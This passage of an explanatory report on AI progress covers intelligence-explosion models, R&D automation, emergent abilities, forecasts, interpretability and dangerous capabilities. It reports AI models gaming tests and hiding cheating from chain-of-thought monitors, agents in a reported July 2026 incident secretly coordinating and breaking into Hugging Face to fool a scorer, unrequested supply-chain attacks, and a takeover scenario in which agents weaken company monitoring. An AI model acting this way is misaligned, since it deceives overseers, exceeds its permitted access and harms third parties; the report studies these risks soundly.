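Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within the ranges that published studies support. Of 200,000 combinations, 49% met both conditions. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose and on data that are often poor. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Researchers also know less about efficiency than about any other input, and estimates of its yearly gain range from 9% to more than threefold.

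The model omits the chips that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also omits the possibility that AI could choose research directions better than any person, which has the opposite effect. It assumes AI never does every task, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if people no longer took part in the research.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that people need for other work. A program can check the results of much of the work on algorithms, such as whether training ran faster. AI could therefore get better far more quickly at improving algorithms, mathematics and coding, while advancing at an ordinary pace in work that nobody can score quickly. Premise 5 of the case for calm would then hold even during an intelligence explosion.

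### How much of the research AI does now

The most detailed measure is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising.

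The rise is steep, but the index has weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check them. The index also measures the share of tasks, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI completely took over 26% of the work and people spread their time over the rest, they would produce only 35% more (1 / 0.74), assuming that output requires the tasks in fixed proportions.

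Anthropic has also estimated how much AI speeds up its overall progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, it reported that staff felt about four times as productive with the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the benefit it had observed. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, guesses instead that making people's work five times as fast would be enough, and it doubts that the productivity gain was really fourfold. In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it still found no sustained doubling.

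That finding is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's own capabilities index has lately risen nearly twice as fast as before, because the estimate's margin of error includes values above and below a doubling. Even if the index is rising faster, the cause could be extra chips as well as AI doing research.

Some of the judgements behind such reports have relied on the opinions of very few people. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* examined Anthropic's February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

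OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in.

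OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a company chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure the AI used in research, not the results. A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may be far more productive, or may be trying a lot of ideas that fail.

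In an outside test of research results, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers and had the papers' authors grade the attempts. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

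Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since. But the pattern matches the rest of the evidence. AI now does much of the building and testing, while people still choose the questions and decide whether an answer is good. By Amdahl's law, those human steps would come to limit the pace of research.

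### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into a single number. They multiply three quantities, each describing one stage of the loop:

1. The return to research is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has gone with about one doubling of efficiency, a return of 1.
2. The response of capability is how much AI gains from better algorithms. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
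3. The response of research is how much each extra point of capability raises research productivity. From what engineers report about their use of AI, the team puts it at about 9% since coding agents appeared.

One doubling of efficiency therefore adds 4.5 points, which raise research productivity about one and a half times. Algorithms then become about one and a half times as efficient, which is roughly 0.6 of a doubling. Because each doubling produces less than another full doubling, the loop would die down without more staff and chips. For the loop to sustain itself, research productivity would have to rise by 15% per point instead of 9%.

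The 0.6 estimate for the strength of the loop is sensitive to its inputs. Some estimates of how fast algorithms improve are as high as tenfold a year, which alone would raise the strength to about 1.2. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many agents, which would lower the strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising. The two METR staff members on the team call their calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

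*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) draws on the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Naam calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9% and 15% imply a factor of less than two. He argues that steady progress already takes exponentially growing resources, that impressive gains in what AI does inside companies lead to much smaller gains in results, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. But he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

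The measured pace of progress cannot settle this disagreement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares AI self-improvement to an epidemic, which grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, however many are ill today. The equivalent number for AI is how much an improvement speeds up later research relative to how much harder that research has become. A company with enough money and chips can progress quickly while its number is below 1, and one that has just passed 1 may see nothing unusual for a while. Even when the number is well above 1, each round of development multiplies a small gain by at most that number, so growth stays slow if the rounds are long.

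Burtsev also shows why measuring a single company may mislead. Suppose two companies each have a loop of strength 0.6, and each improvement at one helps the other with a strength of 0.5, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1, which is enough.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that people may be unable to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. Nearly all the evidence is what companies choose to release.

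A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still add a lot of progress. At a strength of 0.6, every doubling that people and new chips would have achieved anyway leads to another 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, then 0.22, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 doublings. So premise 3 of the case for concern, that the rise may be quick, does not depend on an explosion.

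## How well developers understand and predict progress

A quick rise in capability is easier to manage if developers can see what is coming. Premise 7 of the case for calm is that they understand their methods, but people who say this may mean very different things:

- Knowing the recipe: a developer can say exactly how to build the system.
- Foresight: a developer can say, before building a new system, what it will be able to do.
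- Knowing the mechanism: a developer can explain how the finished system arrives at its answers.

AI developers build each frontier model at a scale that nobody has tried before, so their experience with earlier models is a less certain guide than a brewer's experience with earlier batches. For thousands of years before anyone discovered what yeast does, brewers knew how their beer would taste because they followed reliable recipes and made the same beer again and again.

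Developers do know the recipe, since they wrote it. Outsiders know much less, because companies keep most of the details secret.

The best evidence that developers can predict progress comes from GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted what share of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

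The best explanation of how a trained network computes its answers is for a tiny one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a one-layer network that had learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours. They found that it turned each number into an angle, added the angles and read off the result. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Nobody had programmed this method, but the team could describe it as an algorithm and confirm it by removing parts of the network. Nobody has done the same for an entire frontier model, because those models are far too large.

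### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over all its training text. For several reasons, that average may not show whether the model can do a particular job, which is what a user wants to know.

A rare skill barely affects the average, as with the lists of prime factors. As with time horizons, much also depends on accuracy per step, because most jobs consist of many steps and one mistake can ruin them:

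| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

On the 20-step job, a rise in accuracy per step from 50% to 70% makes no difference a user would notice, but a rise from 90% to 99% turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. A developer who knew the accuracy per step and the number of steps could predict this, but for most real work nobody knows either.

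*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses a different complication in multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on the probability that a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 8%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. It picks the right answer. A larger model that gives them 20% and 25% picks the wrong answer, even though it predicts the right one better, with a loss of 1.61 instead of 2.30.

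Some abilities get worse before they get better. On a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to recognize that a bet was foolish even though it happened to win. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but OpenAI reported that it got nearly every question right.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

People were already arguing about the link between loss and ability in the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In the forum discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant judged that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of ordinary progress, and at first attributed the excitement to marketing. A reply objected that the model's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard test text. People were impressed that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions,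 which they had not expected from any perplexity score.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted it. In several of the paper's examples, including arithmetic, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

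Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in reply that the suddenness came from the scoring (*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, 2023). A test that gives credit only if every digit of a sum is correct produces a jump like the one in the table above, even if accuracy per digit rises smoothly. When they gave partial credit for partly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them more strictly.

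Later work supported parts of both views. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same loss and found that they did about equally well. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. This held even with a smooth scoring rule, so harsh scoring cannot explain every jump.

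The clock-arithmetic network shows that performance can jump suddenly even when a network's weights change gradually. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, and much later its score on new examples rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues could see the general method forming in the weights well before that rise, while the memorised answers still dominated the output. But they knew what to look for only because they had already worked out the finished method.

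Researchers have made progress in predicting abilities before they appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller model size than usual. The amount of this shift let them predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the method gives roughly a year's notice for abilities that someone has thought to test.

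The "mirage" argument is correct that a smooth trend often lies beneath a jump in scores. But it is less reassuring about risk, because harm usually depends on finishing a whole task. An attack on a computer network that gets 19 of 20 steps right may achieve nothing, so a strict scoring rule that gives no credit for partial success is often the relevant one.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In late November 2026, OpenAI published figures that connect loss with abilities in its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these values are not comparable with the losses of nearly 2 in the scaling-law example.

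To make the numbers easier to interpret, the third column below converts each one into the average probability that the model gives to the correct next token. (It is e raised to minus the log-perplexity, which is a geometric mean.)

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
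| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model OpenAI used on open problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before many results began to arrive. Pachocki describes a single message thread in which answers came one after another to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about. He stresses that it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at this level. He says he does not know what new abilities will appear at the next level, and that developers may not be testing for them today.

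Pachocki thinks a similar burst could happen as early as 2027 in research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He grants that this research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. OpenAI's progress already sped up in 2026. He attributes most of the speedup to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

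He admits four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity.
- Nobody knows where the floor is.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how large any step is. If the floor is 0.6, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of the avoidable error, and a further drop to 0.69 would remove 44% of the rest. If the floor is 0.3, those figures are 25% and 15%. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to look slower as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve would not be a reason to worry less.

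### Objections to the measure

The most serious objection to log-perplexity as a measure of intelligence is that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as thezvi points out from OpenAI's own graph in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In that period METR's time horizon grew from minutes to hours, and the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A regulator who watched only log-perplexity would have missed nearly all of this progress, because it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Log-perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2.

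The flat stretch may be partly an illusion, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a text into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 800. If the new one cuts the same text into 900 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 0.89 per token, which looks worse. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for this change. If they don't, the later models improved more than the graph shows.

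Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of text for the test. A company's own code is also risky test material because later training data may contain similar code, which would raise a model's score without making it more capable.

Companies can compare their models when they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, announced that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. For other companies, he suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of tokens, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. The companies would still need a shared test text.

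Google DeepMind researchers raise a different problem, which PYMNTS summarises as the fact that a low score does not prove accuracy. An example shows why. Two models answer yes-or-no questions:

- The cautious model is right 90% of the time. It gives the true answer a probability of 60% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.55.
- The confident model is right only 80% of the time. It gives the true answer 90% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.33.

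A more confident model can have a better loss than another model while making twice as many mistakes. When loss improves a lot, confidence and accuracy tend to rise together, but a small difference in loss between two models may not show which is right more often.

Despite these objections, log-perplexity is still a useful sign that something has changed in a company's base models, but it does not predict their abilities. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the graph, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. thezvi adds that the match between falling log-perplexity and rising mathematical ability does not prove that one caused the other, since many things about AI were improving at the same time.

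### Forecasts that ran too slow

If developers cannot predict the next model's abilities from its loss, perhaps people with a record of good judgement can estimate them. Several groups have made forecasts precise enough to check.

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the best score was about 50%.

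In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

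AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found in 2016 that the typical respondent expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT was doing so in 2022. In the group's 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the survey had put that date at 2060. The 2023 respondents also put the automation of every occupation at 2116, which is hard to reconcile with their 2047 forecast. These forecasts are little help in dating such advances, because the answer shifted by 13 years between surveys and by 69 years depending on how the question was worded.

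Sceptics outside the surveys also misjudged progress. In late 2024 The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* argued that AI was levelling off below human experts. It cited reports of a disappointing OpenAI model and a statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that gains from larger-scale pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's log-perplexity graph, published two years later, suggests that Sutskever's statement was broadly true of pretraining at OpenAI at the time. The forecast failed because it treated a limit on pretraining as a limit on AI as a whole, and capability kept rising through a method that the graph doesn't cover.

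### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026 the share at his company was just over 80%.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. According to Naam, in its fast version AI would complete software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take them more than a year by the end of 2027. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives one of the more generous estimates of the task length AI can manage now, 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. Naam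 finds the scenario more than a hundred times too optimistic when compared with the tasks that AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google. The team has since revised its forecasts, and Naam credits its members with many accurate predictions.

People have tended to expect AI to pass well-defined tests later than it did, and to take over jobs sooner than it did. This pattern rests on a few examples, which are famous partly because the predictions were wrong. Still, it fits the gap between AI's test scores and its performance at real work, and it suggests reading forecasts about tests differently from forecasts about jobs.

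### The spread at the end of 2026

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century. Paul Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He heads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year.

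| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano (November 2026) | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 by late 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (November 2026) | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil (November 2026) | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel (autumn 2026) | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
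| Metaculus, a public forecasting site (July 2026) | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (spring 2026) | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

The rows describe different events, which explains some of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before the summer's results in mathematics, and the institute thinks the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that his 2030 forecast is for superintelligence. But the wording quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* requires less than greatly outperforming all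 humans.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the labels "sceptic" and "believer" suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's middle estimate for full automation of work is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Yet both think even a 20% chance before 2029 is high enough to need a plan. Erdil also made two predictions that anyone can check by the end of 2027: that AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam, and that it will be able to control a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

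Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give the comparison with mathematics as a main reason to expect much faster gains within a year or two, and Pachocki draws the same comparison. But AI research depends on experiments, and OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of its longer research tasks. The comparison could also hold for algorithms, where a program can check the result, but not for choosing what to study.

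The November statements are not independent. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timeline, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview led him to shorten it further. When several experts change their views in the same week after hearing the same argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A year without superintelligence would not show which forecasters to trust either. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving by next November while the other gives it 2%. If it does not arrive, the odds between them become 0.67 to 0.98, so the first forecaster still deserves about 41% of that person's trust. If it does arrive, the odds become about 17 to 1 in the first forecaster's favor, but by then the forecast is too late to serve as a warning.

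### What researchers can read inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works from its internal activity, rather than judging it from the outside as forecasters do. This is difficult because a single unit in the network usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a type of programming error. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its models. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

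Researchers can also use features to follow some chains of reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that a feature for Texas became active between the question and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step to reach its answer.

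The same study shows why developers can't rely only on a model's own account of how it works. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. It had learned that explanation from human text, but had developed the method it used during training.

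Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation of how the model processed only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the computation. Explaining the computation for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of skilled work, and frontier agents write millions of words. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards narrower tools that help with specific safety problems.

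Such tools can detect some things that a model does not write down. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that were linked to recognising a situation as a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. No current method can certify that a dangerous ability or aim is absent. If a search finds no feature for deception, it may have missed the feature, or the model may represent deception in a form that the tool does not separate. Researchers also cannot use these tools to predict what future models will be like, because they can only examine a model that already exists.

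### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, in ordinary language that people and other programs can read. This text, called a chain of thought, is the most practical way for developers to see how a model reasons. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to look for cheating on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. Some of the models being monitored wrote openly that they intended to fool the tests.

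Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the task is too hard for the model to do without notes. A model that needs pages of notes to plan an attack has to write the plan in them, unless it can disguise them. If it can do the task without notes, the text may leave out important parts of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When the hints changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

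Training can also remove evidence of cheating from a model's reasoning. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Christiano and Wiblin report that in 2026 models still sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. A developer therefore has to choose between using the reasoning to train the model and keeping it as reliable evidence.

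Pachocki expects the main methods for checking whether a model is aligned to keep getting worse with the next models, and he expects more models to recognise when they are being trained or evaluated. Such a model may behave well only during tests. He says developers should, for example, develop a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors before they pass an agreed limit.

Monitoring also helps only if someone reads the text in time. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR later used these to reconstruct much of what they were trying to do. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

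## How much capability it takes to be dangerous

The agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were far from any ceiling on AI capability. The cybersecurity test they were taking has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Each kind of harm becomes possible at some level of capability. Even if there is a firm limit on how capable AI can get, AI can become dangerous if that level is below the limit.

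Colour photocopiers became a threat to banknotes long before they could make perfect copies, because a copy only had to fool a busy shop assistant. Proof that no copier could match a printing press would not have removed that threat. Central banks responded by adding metal threads and holograms, which a copier cannot reproduce, and so raised the quality a forger needed.

The dangerous level therefore depends on the world as well as the AI system. It rises when defenders repair flaws, and falls when more people can use a system or the system can make many attempts. An unchanged model can also cross it if someone connects it to better tools. The level differs between harms, so each field needs its own evidence.

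### Routes from capability to harm

The simplest route is misuse, where someone wants to do harm and the system supplies a skill they lack. A small gain in skill matters if many people can use the system. Suppose 10,000 people a year each try something that works once in 100,000 attempts. On average, one succeeds every ten years. If a model makes success ten times as likely, the average rises to one a year.

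A system can also do harm by pursuing a goal that nobody intended. About a decade ago, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over for points instead of finishing the race. This was harmless because the agent could only steer a boat. An agent with the same fault that can also write software has many more ways to raise its score, some of which hurt people. Passwords, information and access to computers help with almost any goal, so an agent may try to get them whatever its task. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident stopped working on their own tasks and gathered these for the group.

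Many fast copies acting together can do what no single copy could. Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of finding the next one. A single agent needs 500 days on average. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them finishes in five days is about one in 14 million. If they share their discoveries, the chance that at least one finds the next step on a given day is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, and the group will almost certainly finish in five days.

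### Breaking into computers

OpenAI classifies its models by how dangerous their abilities are. Under the 2025 version of its rules, a model reaches the top level for cybersecurity, called Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at this level. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had a commercial reason not to give the model this label, which led it to restrict access to the model's full abilities.

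The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the victims rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3% of runs. Astra may be better at these attacks, more inclined to overstep its instructions, or both, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

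In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. They obtained some private data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

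Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written and done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) corrected the first press accounts, which had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The agents already had a trick that produced the answer to any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

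These models pursued a goal that nobody had intended, and they did so as a large group, without anyone misusing them. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and writes that sharing work made the agents far more capable than any one of them alone.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the development of future AI. The group could then seize power if governments and armies had come to depend on those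 systems.

Readers of the post asked how the agents would get from a company's servers to physical force, and one listed seven possible ways, most of which looked unavailable within six months. Evidence supports the first step in Cotra's account, since the July agents went unnoticed for a week without trying very hard to hide from people. The later steps are conjecture, and each would give people another chance to notice. Her 50% is a personal impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close the agents are to a takeover.

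The break-in shows that by July 2026, AI was capable enough to hack into a technology company's servers, at least when hundreds of agents worked together with unusually large computing budgets. A hospital or a small town's water company may be easier to attack.

### Helping beginners make a virus

The best experiment in biology is more reassuring, although the models it tested are now old. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received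 training in the methods.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This null result is weaker than it looks, because so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The results are therefore compatible with AI giving no help or substantial help, but a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

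The models had scored very well on written biology tests but helped little in the lab, partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated how much models with good test scores would help in practice.

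Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist could ask better questions and catch more of the errors. But the trial supplied a laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Models have improved a lot since the trial, at least on METR's software tasks, though nobody knows how much of that progress carries over to laboratory work. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not turned beginners into capable virologists. A new trial would be needed to find out whether later models can.

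### Changing people's minds

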